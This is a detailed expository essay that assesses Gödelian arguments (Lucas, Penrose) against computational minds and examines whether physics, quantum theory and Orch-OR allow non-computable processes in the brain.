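People can be put in the same position. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it.

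### Whether people are consistent

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If human reasoning is inconsistent, the argument does not distinguish people from machines. Turing made this point in 1950, when he noted that people often give wrong answers too, and Hilary Putnam put it to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published.

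Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that people try to remove a contradiction when they notice it in their beliefs, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both sides and eventually assert anything. This fairly describes a machine that applies classical logic without checking its results. But a contradiction could go unnoticed for years without anyone deriving absurdities from it, and in paraconsistent logics a contradiction does not imply everything. A program could also withdraw one of its claims when it finds a conflict, as a person can.

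Mathematicians make lasting mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw until Percy Heawood did in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this case against Penrose. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors by their own standards, and that his argument concerns only what they hold to be "unassailably" true. McDermott found the term too vague, and it is certainly hard to apply in advance. Gottlob Frege took the axioms of his system to be laws of logic, which is as close to unassailable as mathematical claims get, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

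Error also matters for AI, because a neural network that sometimes asserts falsehoods is not a consistent formal system. Turing said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits what an infallible machine can prove, but the brain is evidence only that fallible intelligence is possible.

### Whether people can know that they are sound

Human mathematical reasoning may be consistent, but step 5 of Lucas's argument also requires the person to know that it is. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who believes that people are formal systems can therefore accept that people are consistent but deny that they can prove it.

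Lucas pointed out that there are other ways to establish consistency. Gerhard Gentzen, for instance, proved Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936 using a principle from outside it. But Lucas acknowledged that Gentzen's proof is only as reliable as that principle. A mathematician can check Peano arithmetic using principles from outside it, but it isn't clear how anyone could check all of their own reasoning this way. Lucas also suggested that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, but even if they must, the assumption could be false.

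Penrose holds that mathematicians see that a system's axioms are true of the objects they describe and that its rules preserve truth. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, objects that this is far from settled for the strong systems of set theory. In a 1933 lecture, Gödel said that the view that sets exist independently of us could not satisfy a critical mind or even create the conviction that the axioms are consistent, though he later became the best-known defender of that view. Feferman adds that mathematicians don't need this view to trust their results. Most everyday mathematics can be carried out in fairly weak systems, and logicians can often show that one system is consistent if a less doubtful one is. This supports confidence in ordinary mathematics, but it doesn't show that everything a human mind could ever prove is true.

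### Whether people could identify their own system

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf accepted for the sake of argument that people can construct the Gödel sentence of any system they understand, but he replied that the system describing a human mind might be too complicated to understand. If someone claimed that an enormous program matched Lucas's mathematical ability, Lucas might be unable to construct the sentence that would refute the claim. Benacerraf concluded that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or one does but people cannot understand its specification.

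Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the sentence. Finding it is the easier part of the problem. Cheng explains that a single computable procedure takes any machine's specification and produces a sentence that the machine cannot prove if it is consistent. The harder part is knowing whether the machine is consistent, which no procedure can correctly determine for every machine. A person looking at a program as complicated as a brain would have to know that none of the statements it could ever produce would contradict each other.

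A theorem that Cheng takes from the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski shows that Lucas would contradict himself if he applied the recipe without that knowledge, using a fixed computable rule. Suppose the rule gives, for every consistent machine, a statement that the machine does not produce. (It may also give answers for some inconsistent machines.) Because the rule is computable, some machine M can list all its answers. If that list were consistent, the rule would have to give a statement for M that is not on the list. But every statement the rule gives is on the list, so the list is inconsistent.

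He could avoid this by using insight, rather than any rule, to judge whether each machine is consistent. But that assumes people have an insight that no rule can match, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

David Lewis made a related objection in 1969. He granted that no Turing machine could recognise every truth obtainable by Lucas's method, but saw no reason to think that Lucas could either. Lucas replied that he needed only one such truth to show that he was not a given machine. This is correct if he can establish that the machine is consistent. But to show that he is not any machine, he would need to find the right truth for whichever machine matched him, if one did.

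### Adding the missing sentences

If a machine cannot prove its Gödel sentence, a programmer can add that sentence as a new axiom. Lucas replied that this makes it a different machine, with a different Gödel sentence. The programmer could also add a rule that generates the whole infinite series of such sentences. The resulting system still has a Gödel sentence that is not in the series, and the process can start again. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about retraining an AI to certify their test program, since the retrained AI has its own test program.

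Turing showed in 1939 that if such additions continue far enough into the infinite, in a suitably described order, they yield every truth of the form "every number passes this test", the same simple form as a Gödel sentence. Feferman confirms Penrose's remark that no algorithm fixed in advance can make all these additions. But mathematicians are limited too, because they have to recognise which of the increasingly complicated descriptions of the order are legitimate, and nobody has shown that people can always do that.

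A consistent system can become inconsistent when we add an axiom stating that it is consistent. Feferman's example starts with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, this enlarged system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, although it is not sound. A further axiom stating that the enlarged system is consistent would imply that Peano arithmetic, which is part of it, is consistent too, contradicting the false axiom. Feferman uses this example to correct a statement in *Shadows of the Mind*, one of several technical errors he lists, but he does not think the errors by themselves undermine Penrose's case.

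### Penrose's second argument

Many critics overlooked a different argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which Penrose regarded as the book's central one. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) explains why it is needed with an imagined conversation. An experimenter gives a mathematician the specification of a machine T and tells her that T produces exactly the statements she does. She reasons that she is sound, so T is sound, so T's Gödel sentence is true. The experimenter asks whether she actually asserts that sentence. She shouldn't, because she has only the experimenter's word that T matches her, and if it doesn't, she has no grounds for thinking T is sound. But if she doesn't assert the sentence, it doesn't distinguish her from T.

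Penrose's second argument therefore explicitly assumes the match. David Chalmers, whose case for AI assumes that brains can be simulated, summarised the argument in a 1995 review, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows his version.

1. Suppose that my reasoning is captured by a formal system F.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F together with the assumption that I am F.
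3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But given the assumption, I am F′, so F′ can prove what I have just worked out.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

This version escapes Benacerraf's objection because it does not require anyone to discover which system they are. Chalmers thought its weakest point was the claim to know one's own soundness, and argued that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. The sentence "I do not unassailably believe this sentence" illustrates the problem. If I know that all my unassailable beliefs are true, I cannot unassailably believe the sentence, because it would then be false. But that makes the sentence true, and because I have just proved it, I believe it unassailably after all. This reasoning does not assume that I am a machine. If knowledge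 of one's own soundness already produces contradictions, a contradiction in Penrose's argument is no reason to reject the assumption that I am F.

Penrose again distinguished ordinary mistakes from unassailable beliefs, and maintained that the unassailable beliefs form a sound system. This distinction answers critics who cite errors such as Kempe's, but it doesn't answer the paradox, which is about unassailable belief.

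The logician Peter Koellner examined the argument formally in two papers in 2018, which Cheng summarises. The argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements which themselves mention truth. Without restrictions, such a notion produces the paradox of the sentence "this sentence is false". Logicians have devised several restricted theories that avoid the paradox, but they do not agree on which is best. Koellner built a formal system from one of Feferman's theories. Gödel's disjunction is provable in this system, but Penrose's argument for a non-mechanical mind fails. The claim that the mind is mechanical can be neither proved nor refuted in it, even when the question is limited to arithmetic. One could still hope, as Gödel did, for a better theory of truth in which the argument works. Gödel told the philosopher Hao Wang that clearing up such paradoxes would yield a clear proof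 that mind is not machine.

Feferman rejected Penrose's argument, but he still considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight, inspiration and rules of thumb rather than by checking all possible proofs in order. He wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction. His reason counts against a program that searches blindly through proofs, but many other kinds of program are possible.

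### Savelyev and reasoning that corrects itself

In a 2018 paper, Yasha Savelyev claimed to avoid the known gaps in the argument. He worked directly with Turing machines instead of using Gödel's theorem, and assumed only that a person is sound in answering one limited kind of question. From this, he argued that some thought processes are not computable. He withdrew the paper in January 2020. Its replacement, Savelyev (2020), is a mathematical study that extends Gödel's disjunction and does not claim that the mind is non-computable.

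*Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2022) develops the idea further by considering machines that can output a statement, withdraw it later and perhaps output it again. A statement is part of a machine's stable output if the machine outputs it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards.

A machine that can retract its output can settle on a list that no ordinary machine can produce, the list of exactly those programs that run for ever. It starts by listing every program, then runs them all a little at a time and removes each one that halts. The programs that are never removed are the ones that run for ever. Every step is computable, and this doesn't contradict the halting proof, because at no moment can anyone tell which of the programs still listed will stay there.

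This complicates Gödel's disjunction. An idealised mathematician who corrects her mistakes forever might have a stable output that no ordinary machine can list, even if every process in her brain were computable. The non-computability would then come from the idealisation. Savelyev therefore proves versions of Gödel's theorems that cover stable output and applies them to humanity's mathematics as a whole. If humanity's stable output includes Peano arithmetic and meets a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, then either some relevant process in human brains is non-computable, or there is a true arithmetical statement that humanity will never prove.

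He rejects Turing's reply. Individuals may be inconsistent, but he expects mathematics as a whole to converge on truth. This is reasonable, though he does not prove it. He also thinks Penrose's argument must contain a mistake, because it uses a computable method, turning a machine's specification into a sentence, to show that the person following the method is doing something non-computable.

### Artemov's proof of consistency

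Sergei Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the usual reading of the second incompleteness theorem. He claims that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert originally intended, and that this refutes the Lucas-Penrose argument.

The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures that contain extra, "infinite" elements. A theorem beginning "for every x" must hold for those elements too. The sentence Con(PA), which expresses that no x codes a proof of 0 = 1, is false in some of these structures because one of the extra elements behaves like the code of such a proof, even though it corresponds to no real, finite proof. Artemov argues that Con(PA) is therefore stronger than what Hilbert meant, which was only that no actual finite proof ends in a contradiction.

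Artemov replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with an endless series: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on. Logicians already knew that Peano arithmetic can prove each of these. Artemov adds a computable procedure that constructs the proof for any given number, and a single finite proof in Peano arithmetic that the procedure always works. Given a derivation, the procedure finds the most complex formula in it, uses a definition of truth adequate up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it can't be the last line. No single definition of truth covers every level of complexity, so the series of proofs does not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

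The interpretation is open to dispute, and Artemov discusses one difficulty himself. A trivial procedure could check whether the given number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the check proves the required statement, and if it does, the statement follows from the contradiction. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this procedure always works, but the result gives no reason to believe that arithmetic is consistent. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a meaningful informal proof behind the formal one. To the objection that this requirement depends on an informal judgement, he replies that the standard approach does too, since it assumes that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency.

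Even if Artemov's interpretation is right, it weakens Lucas's argument less than he suggests. Artemov accepts that Gödel's theorem is correct and that Con(PA) is unprovable in Peano arithmetic. Lucas needs only one truth that a person can see and the machine cannot prove, and Con(PA) would still be one. Artemov's result would instead refute the broader idea that a machine cannot check its own consistency. The stronger objections to Lucas are still the older ones about what people can know of their own reasoning.

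### What survives of the argument

In the 1980s, William Reinhardt made Gödel's disjunction precise and proved it in a formal theory of an idealised mathematician. The theory assumes that she knows the laws of logic and the axioms of arithmetic, knows whatever follows from what she knows, knows only truths, and knows that she knows them. Reinhardt and later Timothy Carlson also worked out which claims about machines are compatible with these assumptions.

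| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the arithmetical truths she can know | Yes |
| She knows that some machine does this | Yes |
| She knows of a particular machine that it does this | No |

A mathematician can know that she is equivalent to some machine without being able to know which one, just as a person can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets will win without knowing which. The incompatibility in the last row is the part of Lucas's recipe that remains, and it agrees with Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm. It limits what mathematicians can know about themselves and does not require anything in the brain to be non-computable.

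The proof of the disjunction holds for the idealised mathematician that the theory describes. The logician George Boolos warned that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an actual human mind to be a Turing machine. Savelyev's retracting machines show that the result depends heavily on how the mathematician is idealised.

Gödel's theorems therefore neither refute nor prove the premise that the brain's work is computable. To conclude from Gödel's disjunction that the mind is non-computable, one would have to show that no arithmetical question is absolutely unsolvable. Gödel believed this, but no one has proved it. Penrose also proposed that physics includes a non-computable process, but that claim needs separate evidence.

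## Whether physics allows a non-computable process in the brain

Penrose holds that the mind and brain obey physical laws, and that one of these laws, not yet discovered, has effects that no program can calculate. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no such law exists, because a computer can simulate every physical process to any chosen accuracy.

### Gandy's and Deutsch's versions of the thesis

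In 1980, Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, proposed what he called Thesis M: "What can be calculated by a machine is computable." Copeland and Shagrir (2007) point out in *Physical Computation* that he immediately narrowed this to machines that work in separate steps and involve no chance. He assumed that their parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light, so only a limited number of neighbouring parts can affect any given part in a fixed time.

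The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, fits this description. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, but any number of cells can change at once. Gandy stated his conditions as four axioms and proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a machine satisfying them can. His proof does not show that brains or any other natural objects satisfy the axioms, and he excluded analogue systems.

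*Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) describes a machine made of two computers that seems to meet both of Gandy's physical assumptions and still solves the halting problem. General relativity permits spacetimes in which the first computer runs forever while only an hour passes for the second. The second computer starts with the answer "never halts". The first runs the program being tested and, if it halts, sends a signal that makes the second change its answer. After an hour, the second computer's answer is correct. Gandy's proof does not cover this machine because he assumed that each state follows from the one before it, and an endless computation has no last state from which the final answer could follow. One proposal places the computers near a huge, slowly rotating black hole, but critics dispute whether even that would work. A brain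 has no such surroundings, but the example shows that the limits of computation depend partly on the physics of our universe.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed a broader principle that covers all physical systems, not only calculating machines. Under this principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite resources could produce. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate every system in classical physics, because the possible states of such a system form a continuum, while the machine has only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers. Deutsch's universal machine is therefore a quantum computer. The argument from the brain needs only the weaker claim that a computer can simulate physical systems to any chosen accuracy.

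Both claims are conjectures about nature. Deutsch observes that electronic calculators work because the laws of physics happen to allow physical models of addition and multiplication. Different laws might have ruled these out, or might have allowed a device that solves the halting problem. He compares his principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation can refute either one, but physicists would give up either if a well-tested theory contradicted it. So far, no such theory has contradicted Deutsch's principle. Copeland and colleagues know of no empirical evidence against the thesis but stress that it remains an open question.

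### Continuous quantities and chaos

Classical physics describes voltages and chemical concentrations with real numbers, and for most real numbers no program can print all the digits. A program therefore cannot simulate these quantities perfectly, but it can predict a voltage to within a millionth of a volt using a limited number of digits and short enough time steps. The remaining digits could give a brain non-computable powers only if it could read them without limit, and noise makes that implausible, as it does for networks with real-valued weights.

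Deutsch cites Gregory Chaitin's result that the first few digits of one physical constant could in principle record the answers to all the "interesting" undecidable questions of a formal system. But a program could also contain those digits, since there are only finitely many of them.

Chaos increases the amount of computation needed for an approximation. In the doubling example, predicting a thousand further steps takes about 300 extra decimal digits of the starting value, but the result is still computable.

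A program may be able to simulate a physical system without being able to answer every question about its unlimited future. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* notes that people have designed Turing machines made of colliding billiard balls. Asking whether a certain ball will ever reach a certain place can then amount to the halting problem, even though a program can calculate where every ball is at any given time. The paper calls this kind of non-computability routine, and any laptop with unlimited memory would have it too. Copeland and colleagues distinguish the "bold" thesis, that a computer can simulate the behaviour of any physical system, from a "super-bold" one, that a computer can also answer every question about that behaviour. Only the bold thesis needs to be true for a computer to reproduce what a brain does.

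### Randomness

Many physical events appear to be random, including the release of neurotransmitter at a synapse. In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues asked in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* whether a machine that tosses coins can do anything an ordinary machine cannot. Phillips explains in *Computability and Probabilistic machines* that they found it cannot, provided that the coin's probability of landing heads is a computable number such as 1/2.

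Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin as it works and prints a list of numbers, which may differ from run to run. An ordinary program can list exactly the numbers that have a better than even chance of appearing. It works through every possible sequence of one toss, then of two, then of three, and so on, and follows what the machine would do for each. A sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. When the sequences of a given length that lead to some number have a total probability above one half, the program prints that number. For example, if the machine prints 17 as soon as it tosses a head, the total for 17 is 1/2 after one toss and 3/4 after two, so the program prints 17 when it reaches sequences of two tosses.

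The number of sequences doubles with each toss, so the program may be far slower than the machine. The theorem concerns only what the two can produce, given enough time.

A coin with a non-computable bias would be different, because a machine could count heads to estimate the bias ever more closely and print a sequence of digits that no program can generate. But as with an infinitely precise weight, the non-computable information would have been in the coin from the start, and extracting it would be slow. Ten binary digits take roughly 260,000 tosses, and each further digit quadruples that number. At a thousand tosses per second, thirty digits would take about nine million years, and the bias would have to stay constant throughout.

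Phillips finds the theorem hard to believe. He objects that an endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be non-computable. That is true, but the machine produces a different sequence on every run, and none of them answers a question posed beforehand. Bienvenu's *Probabilistic algorithms in computability theory* attributes a related theorem, which makes this precise, to the same 1956 group and to Gerald Sacks. If a machine with a random source has a nonzero chance of producing one particular infinite sequence, an ordinary program can produce that sequence too. Randomness in neurons therefore gives the brain no new functions, and an engineer who wants real randomness can connect a physical source of it to a computer.

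### Quantum mechanics

In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, Turing suggested that quantum effects in the brain might prevent a computer from simulating it. Standard quantum theory gives this idea little support.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Each state has a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of finding the system in that state. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities are 36% and 64%. Until somebody measures the system, the amplitudes change according to the Schrödinger equation, and a program can calculate them. The outcome of the measurement is random, with the calculated probabilities, so the theorem about coins applies.

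Simulating a quantum system can take an impractical amount of computation. Describing n particles with two states each can require 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is 1,024 for ten particles and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. For three hundred it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large quantum systems may therefore be intractable for ordinary computers, although nobody has proved that no faster method exists. They are still computable. Deutsch showed that his universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. If the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, an ordinary program could still match its abilities in principle, and engineers could try to match them in practice with quantum hardware.

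The general rules of quantum theory leave one gap, because they do not exclude an interaction whose strength is a non-computable number. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel remarked that there was no evidence that quantum systems with a computable description always behave computably. According to a post in the mailing-list thread *non-computable waves*, Ning Zhong partly addressed this in 2000 by proving that the evolution of a single particle under the Schrödinger equation is computable.

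### A wave whose future no program can calculate

Mathematicians have found exceptions, and the best known comes from classical physics. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes how disturbances such as sound spread. They constructed a starting wave whose height a program can calculate at any point to any accuracy. One unit of time later, the wave's height is still continuous, but it is no longer a computable function. On the same mailing list, Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked whether anyone could use this to build a "wave computer" more powerful than a Turing machine.

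The later height at a point depends on the average starting height over a sphere around it and on how quickly that average changes as the sphere grows. The non-computability comes from this rate of change, or slope, because a computable function can have a slope that is not computable. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) describes calculating slopes as an important practical example of a problem that Turing machines cannot solve in general.

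A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Divide part of a line into stretches, one for each program.

1. If program n halts after k steps, put a ripple in stretch n. Give it a slope of 1/2ⁿ at its middle and a width of about 1/2ᵏ. Its height is then less than 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵏ.
2. If program n runs for ever, leave its stretch flat.
3. To calculate the height anywhere to within a millionth, run the first 20 programs for 20 steps each. Every ripple that this misses is lower than 1/2²⁰, which is about a millionth. The height is therefore computable.
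4. The slope at the middle of stretch n is 1/2ⁿ if program n halts and zero if it does not. Anyone who could calculate the slopes could solve the halting problem.

The example depends on infinitely fine detail. On a wave one metre across, the ripple for a program that halts after 34 steps would already be narrower than an atom, and sound waves have no structure at that scale. The starting wave would also have to be exact, because a tiny error in its height can come with a large error in its slope.

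Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, showed that Pour-El and Richards' result depends on what a description of the starting wave must include. If it includes the slopes as well as the heights, a program can calculate the later heights. The same holds in mathematical settings where two waves count as close only if their slopes are also close on average. Copeland and colleagues consider it an open question whether the starting waves that Pour-El and Richards' result requires exist in nature.

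The brain is an unlikely place to find this kind of non-computability. Their general theorem ties it to operations that can turn arbitrarily small inputs into large outputs, such as taking a slope. Charge spreading along a nerve fibre and chemicals diffusing between cells smooth out variations instead of amplifying them.

### The undecidable spectral gap

The second exception comes from quantum physics. Every quantum system has a lowest possible energy, and the spectral gap is the extra energy it needs to reach the next level. The gap helps determine how a material behaves, and physicists want to know whether it persists as the number of atoms grows without limit. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved that no algorithm can answer this for every description of how neighbouring atoms interact. To prove it, they designed a flat grid of atoms that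 encodes the halting problem.

1. The strengths of the interactions contain the digits of a number n.
2. The lowest-energy state of the atoms represents the whole history of a computation, which reads n and then runs a universal Turing machine on it.
3. An extra interaction adds energy if the machine halts.
4. The energy from a single computation would fade away as the grid grew. A pattern of tiles that never repeats therefore divides the grid into squares of many sizes, each with its own copy of the computation, and the energies add up.
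5. A link to a second system turns this difference into a gap. If the machine halts on n, the gap is at least 1. If it runs for ever, there is no gap.

The undecidable question concerns an infinite grid. For any finite number of atoms, a program can calculate the energy levels to any accuracy, though slowly. But nobody can calculate in general the size at which the behaviour changes, so a grid that has shown no gap up to a billion atoms may have one at a larger size. The atoms are also highly artificial, and their interactions must have exactly the designed strengths.

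*Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, July 2026) shows how much this exactness can matter. It examines a later version of the construction in which the atoms form a chain. Marker atoms divide the chain into segments, and each segment lowers the energy by a tiny amount that depends on its length. For a segment of w atoms, the amount is at most 1/2 raised to the power 2ʷ, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for five atoms and 10⁻³⁰⁸ for ten. If each marker also raises the energy by a fixed one billionth, every segment of five or more atoms raises the energy overall, and whether the chain has a gap no longer depends on whether a long computation halts. A program can then determine whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a certain length. The same is true if each marker raises the energy by any other fixed amount, however small. The proof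 covers only this family of chains, so undecidability in other systems may be more robust to small changes.

Copeland and colleagues take the spectral gap theorem as a sign that a non-computable brain might be compatible even with current quantum mechanics. That inference seems too strong, because a brain has a finite number of atoms and works for a finite time, and the behaviour of every such system remains computable under the theorem.

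### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Standard quantum mechanics does not include the non-computable process Penrose needs, so he proposes to change it. In the 1990s, he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that are made of a protein called tubulin and form part of the skeleton of every neuron.

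1. Tubulin molecules enter superpositions of two or more states.
2. The superposition spreads over many tubulins, and something shields it from its surroundings.
3. In each of the superposed states, mass sits in slightly different places. According to general relativity mass curves spacetime, so the states correspond to different spacetimes. Penrose argues that such a combination is unstable and collapses to a single state by itself, without any measurement.
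4. The outcome of the collapse is neither random nor computable.
5. The outcome influences how neurons fire, and each collapse is also a moment of experience.

The third step comes with a formula for how long the superposition lasts:

τ ≈ ħ / E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, roughly the energy needed to pull one arrangement out of the other's gravitational field. Collapse happens sooner when the displaced mass is larger. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, which matches a common rhythm of brain activity, E must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the typical heat energy of a molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that reaching this energy takes about 20 billion tubulins. A single tubulin would remain in superposition for about 16 years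 if nothing else disturbed it.

Nothing in this formula makes the outcome non-computable. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same collapse time in the 1980s, in a model where the outcomes are random with known probabilities, so a program with a source of random numbers could simulate them. The fourth step is an additional assumption, and Penrose's main reason for it is his argument from Gödel's theorem. He has also pointed to work on quantum gravity by Robert Geroch and James Hartle. They noted in 1986 that a theory that adds up all possible shapes of spacetime might run into an undecidable problem, because no program can determine for every pair of four-dimensional shapes whether they are the same. Their work suggests where non-computability might enter, but no theory yet implies that it does.

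Penrose (2019), in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, concedes that computers can simulate a huge range of physics very precisely, including the gravitational waves from colliding black holes. He looks for an exception in the gap between general relativity and quantum theory, and maintains that suitable experiments should be able to detect the collapse of the quantum state.

A quantum theory of consciousness need not involve a non-computable process. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rival proposal by Hartmut Neven of Google, in which experience arises when a superposition forms, not when it collapses. The paper notes that on such quantum theories today's AI systems could not be conscious but a quantum computer might be. A quantum computer computes the same functions as a laptop, so someone could accept that experience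 needs quantum effects and still expect ordinary computers to match everything that people can do.

### How long superpositions last in the brain

A superposition loses its quantum character when it becomes entangled with its environment, such as nearby ions and water molecules, a process called decoherence. Orch-OR works only if the superposition in microtubules lasts until gravity collapses it.

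Tegmark (1999) calculated in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* that quantum superposition in the brain does not survive nearly long enough. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński calculated much longer times in their reply, *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that they accepted his result for whole neurons but argued that he had modelled the wrong kind of superposition in microtubules. It also gives two values, one for collisions with ions and one for the influence of nearby electric dipoles.

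| Superposition | Source of the estimate | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron both firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Microtubule, disturbed by dipoles | *Quantum Models of Mind* | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule, disturbed by ions | *Quantum Models of Mind* | 10⁻⁹ |
| Microtubule, with revised assumptions | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Microtubule surrounded by a gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
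| For comparison: neural activity | Tegmark | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

Only the estimate with the gel reaches the 25 milliseconds in the earlier example. It assumes that actin, another protein of the cell's skeleton, sets into a gel that orders the water around the microtubules. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that energy from the cell's metabolism could counteract decoherence, much as a power supply keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. The sceptical review *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark and calls his estimates conservative.

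All these figures are calculations, and those for microtubules differ by a factor of up to a thousand trillion (10¹⁵), so they depend heavily on their assumptions. Nobody has measured a superposition lasting for milliseconds in a living neuron. The dispute is only about quantum effects. If Hagan and colleagues are right, microtubules might carry out quantum computation, which an ordinary computer can simulate given enough time and memory. Orch-OR fails if Tegmark is right, whether or not physics allows non-computable processes.

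### Searching for gravitational collapse

In Diósi's version of the theory, repeated collapses jostle particles at random, which makes charged particles give off radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation for about two months with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. They reported in *Nature Physics* in 2021 that they had found no more radiation than known sources would produce.

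The less the theory spreads out the mass of each atomic nucleus, the more radiation it predicts. In the simplest version, which follows a suggestion by Penrose, the spread in the germanium crystal is about 0.05 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The experiment found no extra radiation, so the spread must be at least 0.54 ångströms, which rules out this version. In 2025 the XENON collaboration, using a dark-matter detector in the same laboratory, reported a limit about five times stricter than the best earlier one.

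A version of the model with a larger spread would still fit the data, and Penrose has said that collapse as he conceives it need not produce this radiation at all. The consequences for Orch-OR are still serious, because a larger spread weakens the gravitational effect and the theory then needs more tubulins for each collapse. Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues concluded in 2022 that Orch-OR is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest version of gravitational collapse. These experiments bear on whether gravity causes collapse. They don't test whether collapse is computable, because the model they exclude was itself computable, and detecting the radiation would have confirmed that computable model.

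### Anaesthetics and light in microtubules

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues tested this in rats in 2024. They injected some rats with epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules, then gave them the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright when they are on their backs, a large difference relative to the variation between animals.

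If other laboratories confirm it, this result will be good evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, and so perhaps in consciousness. It is much weaker evidence for quantum effects. Neurons also transport materials along microtubules, and a drug that stiffens microtubules could change how a neuron responds to an anaesthetic through ordinary chemistry. The rat experiment did not measure a quantum state, although Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the experimental evidence as a whole supports a quantum theory of consciousness based on microtubules. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether anything in the rats was non-computable.

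Optical experiments come closer to showing quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that the absorbed energy travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, several times further than a conventional model predicts, and that two anaesthetics shorten the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules re-emit about 18% of the light they absorb, compared with about 11% for separate tubulin. They attribute this to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together.

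These measurements suggest that some cooperative quantum effects survive in warm proteins, but the distances and times are small. The energy travels 6.6 nanometres, which is less than the 8-nanometre length of a single tubulin unit, and tryptophan holds it for only a few billionths of a second, about a millionth of the duration of a nerve pulse. The experiments also used purified protein and ultraviolet light from outside. Babcock and colleagues calculated the expected superradiance on ordinary computers, so if it occurs in living neurons, it is a quantum process in the brain that a program can simulate.

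### What evidence of a non-computable process would look like

Deutsch describes a conceivable experiment on computability itself. Suppose a physical theory implies that a certain device determines, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. Ordinary computers can run the same programs in parallel. If the device ever answers "runs for ever" for a program that later halts on one of the computers, the theory is false. Agreement on any number of cases would not prove the theory, since a finite list of answers is always computable. Scientists would have to trust the theory for the same reason they trust the physics behind an electronic calculator, which is that the theory as a whole has passed many other tests.

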